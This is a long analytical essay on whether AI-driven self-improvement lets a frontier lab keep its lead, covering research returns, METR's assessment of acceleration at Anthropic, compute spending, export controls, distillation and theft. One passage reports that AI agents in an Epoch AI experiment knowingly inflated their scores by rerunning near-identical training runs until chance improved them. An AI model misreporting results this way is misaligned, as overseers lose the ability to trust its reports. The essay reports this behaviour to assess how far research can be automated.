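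Another argument for large gains starts with a slower lab. If a lab's progress would collapse with a thirtieth of its present researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly, then perhaps it would speed up greatly with 30 times as many, each thinking 30 times faster. But the two effects needn't be symmetrical. A restaurant may gain little from adding hundreds of cooks to the same kitchen, even though losing most of its cooks would ruin it.

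The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has a broader objection, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that models will become central to building their successors, but expects friction to keep the process from running away. If a lab always loses half of its AI's research to mistakes and duplication, κ falls by half and everything takes twice as long, but an accelerating curve still accelerates. The curve changes shape only if the share lost grows as the AI improves. That could well happen if, for example, thousands of agents duplicate one another's work or people have to review ever more results before anyone can act on them.

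### What happens when AI does the research alone

The best evidence that AI can't yet close the loop comes from two experiments in 2026 that gave agents a whole research problem.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which AI agents had to invent a post-training method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing that technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for time lowers the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

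Both agents also overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. If a lab has to check every result its agents report, the checking will take up much of the labour they save, which is the kind of friction that worries Lambert.

The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so having the idea wasn't enough. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

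*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on less well-defined problems, the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. R&D World reports that the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". A second model, in a different software set-up, failed in much the same way.

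Two papers and one training method are a small sample. The graders in the second study had also just written their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them stricter. Even so, both studies found that their agents were much better at carrying out a plan than at coming up with a good one, which matches what OpenAI reported about its own agents.

It isn't clear how much this matters for compounding, since better AI can speed up research without doing it alone. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't invent a new post-training method, had already post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. If Anthropic is right about where most progress comes from, that skill may matter more to a lab than originality.

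There is also some evidence that better models make better researchers. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models improve a training method on a task with clear scores. It found that they differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the winning entries combined techniques similar to published ones, but a lab with the better model would still have got more out of the same chips.

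### Anthropic's doubled pace

The strongest evidence that the loop is already speeding up research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

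The speed-up surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This may be partly because outsiders see only released models, which on their own are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. A sustained acceleration is much easier to see when unreleased models are included.

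Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the chips are fixed, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that labour would have to rise about tenfold today.

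Cotra considers this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with it, but people's estimates of their own speed-up have been badly wrong before.

Cotra's last step is also relevant to whether the doubling will continue. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more AI labour to hold its new pace, and the speedup from a one-off improvement in its tools would fade. She thinks it more likely that the help from AI keeps growing, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

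Outsiders can't easily judge how far to trust this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and the two experiments above suggest that AI is weaker on tasks without them. A year of data can't determine r either. Ord shows that no finite stretch of the curve can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's shape.

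Still, the assessment makes it hard to argue that AI contributes little to AI research. It seems more likely than not that better AI now meaningfully speeds up frontier progress, but it is still unclear how large the returns to research are and how much compute limits them.

Anthropic may have sped up without pulling away from its rivals. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. That could mean the other labs have sped up less, or only that they haven't released their best models yet. If OpenAI and Google doubled their pace at about the same time as Anthropic, its lead in months would be no longer than before, though each month would represent twice as much progress.

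## Chips, money and researchers: what feeds a lead or wears it down

For a lead to grow in months, the leader needs something its rivals lack. The obvious candidate is compute.

### From better models to more chips

A better model should attract customers and investors. Their money buys compute, which speeds up research and leads to a still better model.

Anthropic's rise fits this pattern. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the company was well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. But customers liked its models, and Epoch AI found that its revenue had grown tenfold a year since first reaching an annual rate of $1 billion, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. Its compute spending has also grown quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending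 is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year.

So the loop seems to work, but it didn't protect the lab that started with more chips.

By late 2026 the two companies were close on most financial measures. The table combines figures from Epoch AI, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year.

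| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion | heading for about $70 billion |
| Compute spending | nearly $40 billion a year, at the third-quarter pace | about $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Future commitments, nearly all for compute | $901 billion | about $750 billion |
| Valuation | about $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

Google is harder to compare because its AI lab shares chips with the rest of the company. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips for Google DeepMind and about 1.7 million for OpenAI. Google can also pay for AI out of its other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" given Google's announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

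The loop can also weaken when a lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If he is right, a few months of weaker models were enough to slow revenue growth. Anthropic's costs are much less flexible. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time, while some of its contracts require it to pay for compute even if it doesn't use it. About $71 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing, or draw on its savings, just to pay for its compute.

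New data centres also take time to build. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that some of the capacity Anthropic has signed up for won't start until 2028 or later. A lead in released models has rarely lasted more than a few months, so the lead may change hands several times before the chips today's leader is buying arrive. Investors can shorten the wait by paying in advance, but they have valued Anthropic and its closest rival, OpenAI, almost equally, so they are funding OpenAI just as generously.

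Much of the leader's money also goes to its competitors. Anthropic rents compute from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also build AI. According to Parekh, a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus lists $111 billion for Google's cloud business alone. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first and may learn enough about its compute requirements to inform their own strategies. It has begun leasing data centres through other partners to reduce this dependence.

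### Selling access or keeping the chips

A lab can't run experiments on a chip while using it to answer customers' questions. More chips would ease the conflict, but they are scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year.

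Anthropic has kept most of its compute for itself. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. Revenue in those six months was about $16 billion, or more than five dollars for each dollar spent on compute to serve customers.

If Anthropic had stopped selling and given all its compute to research, its research compute would have risen by at most half. With spending growing fourfold a year, it could get the same increase by waiting three and a half months. Without sales, it would also have to pay for further growth from savings or new investment. Selling looks clearly better for a lab that expects the race to last for years.

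The answer could change for a lab that thinks it is a few months from closing the loop. The extra chips would arrive when they were most useful, and the growth it gave up might have come too late to matter. Anthropic could probably afford this for a while. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, nearly twice its compute bill for the coming year. He reads the prospectus as a plan to close the loop, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

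### Why starting later gets cheaper

Chips get better and more plentiful for everyone, so a follower reaches each stage later than the leader did, but with more compute than the leader had at that stage. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the amount of AI agent work it could support grew 4.6-fold.

We can add this to the earlier model of two labs, which assumed that each had a fixed stock of chips. If C(t) is a lab's compute at time t, starting at 1, then

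dR/dt = κC(t)A.

Once a lab enters the self-improvement loop, its progress depends on the total compute it has used since then. A six-month head start gives the leader a fixed advantage in compute used. As chips multiply, the follower needs less and less time to use that much compute.

The table shows the follower's lag if it enters the loop six months after the leader. In the middle column, both labs' compute grows 2.6-fold a year. In the right-hand column, the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending, while the follower's still grows 2.6-fold.

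| Month | Lag with equal growth | Lag if the leader's compute grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 12 | 3.4 months | 4.3 months |
| 18 | 2.0 months | 4.5 months |
| 24 | 1.2 months | 5.5 months |
| 36 | 0.4 months | 8.4 months |

With equal growth, the lag almost disappears within three years whatever the returns to research, even though the follower learns nothing from the leader. The same effect would shorten how long a leader could safely pause.

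The capability gap doesn't have to shrink when the lag does. If r is 1 and software efficiency doubles every six months on the original chips, the leader's software is about 2.4 times as efficient as the follower's in every row of the middle column.

In the right-hand column, the follower gains at first but then falls further behind. General growth in compute therefore wears down a lead only if the leader can't keep outspending its rivals. The commercial loop matters mainly because it might let the leader keep outspending them. Fourfold growth can't continue for long, though. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of about a third. A lab that quadrupled its spending every year would soon need most of the world's new chips.

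### Buying a place: Meta and xAI

Money alone has not put Meta at the front. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. It also offered some researchers pay packages reported at more than $100 million. Meta's capital spending that year was about $72 billion, although this also covered the rest of its business. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of Meta's compute went to the new lab, but thought the lab probably didn't have the most compute in the industry.

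By October 2026, 16 months of very heavy spending had given Meta a competitive model, Muse Wonder. The model was roughly level with the best Chinese one, but Meta was still outside the top three.

Elon Musk's xAI briefly led Artificial Analysis' index with Grok 4 in July 2025, two years after the company's launch, and in January 2026 it announced that it had raised another $20 billion. But it didn't stay in front, and Epoch AI estimates that it probably ranked fifth in compute among the frontier labs in 2025.

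SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since become one of the leader's suppliers. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Parekh reports that AI drove SpaceX's first profit as a public company. If a shortage of chips had been the main thing holding xAI back, we might expect SpaceX to have kept more of them. But SpaceX may have found renting out chips more profitable than trying to catch up.

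Google is the best example of a rich follower succeeding. It trailed OpenAI after ChatGPT came out, then took first place on Epoch's index in 2025. But Google already had a large, experienced research organisation, and it designs its own chips. These three cases suggest that money can get a lab close to the frontier within about two years but can't reliably keep it there.

Automation might improve a rich follower's chances, since it turns chips into research labour. But the follower's automated researchers are only as good as its own models, unless it can rent better ones from the leader.

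### Whether researchers still matter

Automation could make human researchers either more or less important to a lab, depending on how much direction its agents need. By OpenAI's count of workdays in August 2026, people did about a quarter of the total. Suppose a tenth of the researchers leave. If the agents can carry on without them, the lab loses about 2.4% of its working time. If the agents need those people to set tasks and check results, it loses 10%. (This counts all workdays as equally valuable, which they surely aren't.)

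The labs' complaints about limited human attention suggest they are closer to the second case. For now, automation may raise the value of the best researchers, because each of their decisions directs more work. But in a closed loop, a lab would lose little labour when a researcher left. The main loss would be whatever knowledge that person took to a rival.

OpenAI is still one of the two leading labs despite losing some very senior people. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Mira Murati, its former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines the following February. But a group of former OpenAI staff also founded its strongest competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. Departures seem to have hurt OpenAI less through lost work than through competition from Anthropic.

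Repeating this is much harder now. In 2023, Anthropic could compete with $433 million worth of compute, which would last about four days at its current rate of spending. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts how six newer labs with famous founders will do. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $8 billion, has the earliest median date for a frontier model, April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. Thinking Machines has the highest compute forecast, with a median of 0.9 gigawatts by the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate data centres are heading towards 10 gigawatts.

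FutureSearch also doesn't expect the six new labs to hire many senior people away from the three leading labs. Its median forecasts are that each will have between 2 and 14 of their former senior staff in August 2027. Reflection AI, which has the highest forecast, released its first model in October. The model scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' index, when a place in the top five required 54. FutureSearch concludes that investors in the new labs must be betting against recursive self-improvement, since these labs would probably arrive too late if it happened soon. FutureSearch's date ranges are extremely wide, but the gap in compute between the new labs and the leading ones is hard to dispute.

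### Chip controls between countries

Governments can also affect who gets compute. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that these restrictions have given the US a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by buying chips the US government approved for sale, smuggling others, ordering from foreign manufacturers through intermediaries, and renting chips in other countries. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips it used remotely in Thailand.

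A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this last route. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. If Moonshot then progressed at half the leader's speed, a lag of seven months would grow to 13 months in a year. The lag would grow more slowly if the less frequent releases were also bigger improvements.

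A lag of that size would match the first of two futures described in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). In that scenario, the US tightens its controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models, and by 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the second, the US leaves the gaps in its controls open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also adopts AI faster at home and sells cheap, good-enough systems around the world. Anthropic doesn't say how likely it thinks either future is.

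Its case for controls is that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and the effect should get stronger as AI does more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the gap keeps widening, the right-hand column of the table above is the better guide, and the lead should eventually lengthen.

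IFP expects less from chips alone. It attributes a lead of about eight months to the present tenfold chip advantage, and thinks an advantage of well over a hundredfold would add only several more months. This makes sense if each tenfold increase adds a similar number of months. IFP's best case, a lead of more than two years, also requires an end to unauthorised distillation, in which Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American ones.

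Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips, and give labs that are short of compute more reason to use it efficiently. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and still can't make advanced memory at scale or obtain the most advanced chipmaking machines. It also argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its competitors, but some Chinese executives also name the chip shortage as a chief constraint.

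The reply about chips is fairly convincing for 2028 but less so for the longer term, since a decade would give China much more time to build its own chip industry. The reply about algorithms is weaker. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency doubles every six months, a rival with equally good software but a tenth of the chips would be about 12 months behind. IFP puts the actual lag at about eight months. National totals are only a rough guide to what any one lab has, but the shorter lag suggests that Chinese labs get unusually good results from the chips they can use. Scarcity may have made them more inventive, or they may be getting some of their progress from American labs.

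## How techniques reach rivals

A lab's methods are much harder to keep from rivals than its chips. Diffusion is the spread of techniques and capabilities from the leader to its rivals, by any route. The model of two identical labs left it out, which is a major omission because a follower that can borrow from the leader doesn't have to rediscover everything the leader found.

How much a rival gains depends on what reaches it. A rival that learns of an idea knows what is worth trying. If it gets the recipe, including the data and training settings, it also knows how to carry out the idea. If it gets a finished capability, such as a copy of a model's weights, it can use the result at once but may learn nothing about how to make the next model.

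### Products, papers and people

The leader reveals an idea whenever it releases something new. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, every other lab learned that training models to reason at length worked. OpenAI hid the full text of the model's reasoning, so rivals still had to work out a method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months later, in January 2025. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study from an American think tank, puts R1 only about 3 points behind the American frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

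Anyone can read a published paper the day it appears, but using the technique it describes is harder. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, two of the models had probably seen the paper that described the target method, and neither could reproduce the full gain. A team of experienced people might have done better, but papers often leave out details and failed attempts that would help such a team.

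Researchers who change jobs can immediately tell their new employer some of what the papers omit, but the employer may need a year or more to turn it into a model. Each researcher knows only part of a training recipe, which is of limited use without the compute to follow it. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, is still far from the frontier, and Meta's expensive hires of 2025 haven't put it in the lead.

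### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the finished model the same day. The largest recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

Open-weight models mostly help labs that are well behind. The leading companies keep the weights of their best models private, so the best open weights come from followers and are several months behind, as Epoch AI found. A lab that downloads them can reach that level immediately, but can't use them to overtake the leaders.

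### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, gives a follower something closer to the leader's best work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial uses. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is about rivals who distil a lab's models without permission.

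The teacher's outputs can serve as example answers, as practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or as grades for the student's own attempts. In each case the student gains part of a capability the teacher already has, but not the method that produced the teacher.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the labs, MiniMax, was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

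Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers, from further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, and over 23 million by Moonshot. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a stronger claim the same month. Their joint advisory on distillation (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out only a few weeks after Claude Fable 5. If the agencies are right, a follower was learning from the leader's newest public model almost immediately. Pretraining takes months, though, so the data probably affected only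 the later stages of Kimi K3's training.

These accusations call for some caution. SCSP notes that Anthropic's earlier counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors. The agencies also list GPT-5, which came out about seven months after R1, among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. The list might refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but it can't describe how DeepSeek trained the original R1.

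It is even harder to tell how much distillation achieves. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could produce large improvements with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. The student model's general reasoning improved, which helped it even in fields that the exchanges hardly covered.

Kimi K3 suggests that the transfer is less even than that. Anthropic's co-founder writes in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that it typically matches or trails the best American models on the main benchmarks but is brittle in places. Its hacking skills are much weaker than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this may be because Moonshot trained it mainly on Claude's answers about other subjects. That would fit the accusations, but the pattern would be the same if Moonshot had simply put less work into hacking.

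The history of the gap doesn't show how much distillation helped either. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025. The gap had widened to 9 points by November 2025, even though the agencies say the distillation campaigns had been running since late 2024. SCSP points out that benchmarks can't distinguish gains due to distillation from Chinese labs' own progress.

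After Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China could close the gap quickly even if American labs pulled ahead again. American labs did pull ahead again, and by October Kimi K3's successor was well behind them. Distillation may be better at bringing a follower close to the frontier than at keeping it there.

### Leaks and theft

An accidental leak can pass on anything from an idea to a full set of weights, as soon as someone notices it. Followers can leak information too. Anthropic says that DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude to collect the answers. One customer, an employee of a Chinese technology company, was analysing internal documents that included the full specifications and strategic objectives of the company's flagship AI programme. The documents therefore reached Anthropic, an American lab, which neither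 the employee nor, presumably, DeepSeek had intended.

Theft could be the fastest route. Stolen code shows in detail how to build a model, and stolen weights are a finished model that the thief can run as soon as it has enough chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that American AI companies are far from secure against a determined government. It warns that if they race to superhuman AI, China could have the same capabilities right afterwards.

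Thieves now use AI too, and two cases in Anthropic's September report show how quickly they can work. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. Within several days they had worked out the product's architecture, its parts and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. In the other case, criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Frontier labs presumably have better defences than these victims, but their secrets are also more valuable.

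A rival that stole the leader's model weights once would draw level when it got them running, but would fall behind again if it had fewer chips or weaker methods. If it could steal every new model, the leader's faster research would do little to preserve the lead.

### How much a follower borrows

Gan's model puts all these routes into one equation:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap.

Here δ (delta) is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower gains less from diffusion as it gets closer to the leader, and once it catches up it can advance only through its own research. Distillation should work roughly like this, since a student model has less to learn from a teacher that is only slightly better.

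Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower starts 0.0585 lower, a lag of six months. The follower's own research adds about 0.00162 a month, and δ is 0.106.

Suppose that the leader now stops. Without diffusion, the follower would need 0.0585 ÷ 0.00162, or about 36 months, to catch up. With diffusion, and with own research constant at a, the gap G shrinks at the rate a + δG. It then takes

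T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months to reach zero, which comes to about 15. In the full model the follower's own research speeds up as its chips multiply and its AI improves, and the time falls to 12 months.

At the start, diffusion adds 0.106 × 0.0585, or 0.0062 a month. The follower's own research adds about 0.0014, because its AI is still below the level at which Gan defines the 0.00162 rate. Diffusion therefore accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

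That percentage is inferred from two guesses. The AI Futures Project estimates, as a matter of judgement, that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan took a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from this source and chose the model's parameters to match.

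The reasoning is that a follower keeping pace entirely through its own research would cover six months' worth of progress in about six months, or less if its research was speeding up. If it would need 12 months on its own, it must be borrowing much of its progress. The estimated share depends heavily on the lag, though. In Gan's simpler calculation with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up implies that the follower borrows 94% of its progress if it is four months behind, but only 58% if it is eight months behind.

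Another reason to think 81% is too high is that it implies the follower's own research is about as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7% of its compute. IFP estimates that China has access to about a tenth as much AI compute as the United States. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a tenth of the compute would give about a third of the speed. His variants with stronger followers suggest that such a country would borrow a little over half of its progress and catch up in eight or nine months, so the leader might not keep its lead for a full year.

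There is less sign of borrowing among the leading American labs. Raman and colleagues found that a stronger rival didn't predict a stronger next model, but they measured strength by users' votes, which could easily miss the spread of techniques that matter for research.

Even if the exact share is wrong, the equation shows how long security could delay the follower. Halving δ would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months. Gan doesn't model what either would cost.

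### If the leader speeds up

So far the leader has stood still, but in a race for self-improvement it would be accelerating. Suppose that its speed v grows at a steady rate k, and that the follower's own research is too slow to matter. The gap then grows by v each month and shrinks by δG. After a while it settles at

G = v / (k + δ).

To turn this into a lag, we need to know how long the leader took to cover that distance. In the last τ months it covered v(1 − e^(−kτ))/k. Setting this equal to the gap gives

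τ = ln(1 + k/δ) / k.

The table uses Gan's δ of 0.106.

| Growth of the leader's speed (k) | Speed doubles every | Settled lag | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 9.4 months | unchanged |
| 0.05 a month | 14 months | 7.7 months | 1.8 times as large |
| 0.1 a month | 6.9 months | 6.6 months | 3.3 times as large |
| 0.3 a month | 2.3 months | 4.5 months | 37 times as large |

The faster the leader accelerates, the shorter the follower's lag in time, even as the gap in capability keeps widening. An accelerating lab makes much of its progress in the most recent few months, so a follower can be far less capable and still be only a few months behind. The lag never settles above 1/δ, or 9.4 months, and the follower's own research would shorten it.

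All of this depends on the strong assumption that δ stays fixed, so that when the leader makes ten times as much progress in a month, ten times as much reaches the follower. Some routes probably couldn't carry that much more. People won't change jobs ten times as often just because research has sped up, and a follower still needs time to train a model on whatever it has collected. If the follower could absorb only a fixed amount each month, diffusion would have the same effect as a little extra research by the follower, and an accelerating leader's lead would grow in months as well as in capability.

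Security could also lower δ. With k at 0.1, halving δ would lengthen the settled lag from 6.6 months to 10.6. But AI might raise δ, because a follower's agents could read papers, test guesses and study the leader's products much faster than people can. MiniMax's 24-hour switch to a new Claude model suggests that at least the data collection can already be very fast.

### Hoarded ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that leads in AI would last. He imagined AI progress resembling the Industrial Revolution but running 10 to 100 times faster. Each project discovers ideas and either shares or hoards them, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The leader can use all public ideas plus its own hoard, which is the largest. It therefore finds ideas faster than any single rival, and its hoard grows faster too, even if the rest of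 the world combined discovers far more.

He also expected hoarded techniques to be fairly safe. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he doubted they would speed up nearly as much as research.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) says he had earlier made a serious mistake by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else.) Suppose a project is 90 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 30 ideas a year, which gives it a three-year lead. If progress then becomes ten times faster for everyone, 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months, and the project would need to be 900 ideas ahead to stay three years in front.

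Whether the leader's hoard can grow that much depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway one after the other. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. This matches the earlier result for two labs that share nothing. If the leader instead discovers only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public sources, most of its acceleration comes from something like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks a lot.

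This 90% is illustrative, and it measures something different from Gan's 81%, the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader. But in both arguments, a lead in time can shrink while a lead in capability grows.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff might get far enough ahead to dominate. He also still expected secrets to leak more slowly than research sped up, but he was no longer sure that this would offset the shrinking.

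His correction may apply less well to the labs of 2026 than to the world he was imagining. A few companies now do much of the work at the frontier, and each has methods it hasn't published. Automation could increase the share of progress that comes from inside each lab, since a lab's agents can build on one another's results without anyone outside seeing them. If nearly all of the leader's progress came from its own work, the labs would gain little from shared progress and the lead in time would stop shrinking, but nothing in the argument implies that it would grow.

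### Using the leader's model to build the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that a lab could lose the lead it gained through self-improvement by selling access to its best model. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. If OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8, a rival could use that model to build the equivalent of GPT-9, pulling ahead while spending much less because it never paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

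A follower can go further than distillation, which copies the leader's answers, by using the leader's AI to do research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude in 2026 to develop its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning tasks and to advance its research on model architecture. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent for its own software development. MiniMax also claims that its M2.7 model helped to train itself. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, worries that Chinese developers are making lasting gains from each generation of American models just as AI starts to speed up AI research.

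We can add Whitfill's point to the earlier model of two labs with equal chips. We set r = 1, so the leader's software doubles every six months, and start the follower six months behind. The follower can rent AI as good as the leader's was one month earlier, and can use as much of it for research as it could use of its own AI. Its lag falls to 3.1 months after half a year, 2.0 after a year and 1.2 after two years, and keeps falling towards one month, the delay between the leader having a model and selling it. This is a best case for the follower, since we ignore the price of access and assume that a rented model is as useful as one the lab built and understands.

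The leader can forbid rivals to use its models for AI research. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, but the distillation campaigns show how hard such a ban is to enforce. Anthropic says that when it shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Ordinary research is also harder to spot than distillation, because a request to fix a training script looks much the same whoever sends it. Bans might work better against American rivals, which have more to lose from a lawsuit. The leader could also limit how much each customer can use, which would hinder rivals if automated research needs enormous numbers of agents, but the limits would also restrict honest customers.

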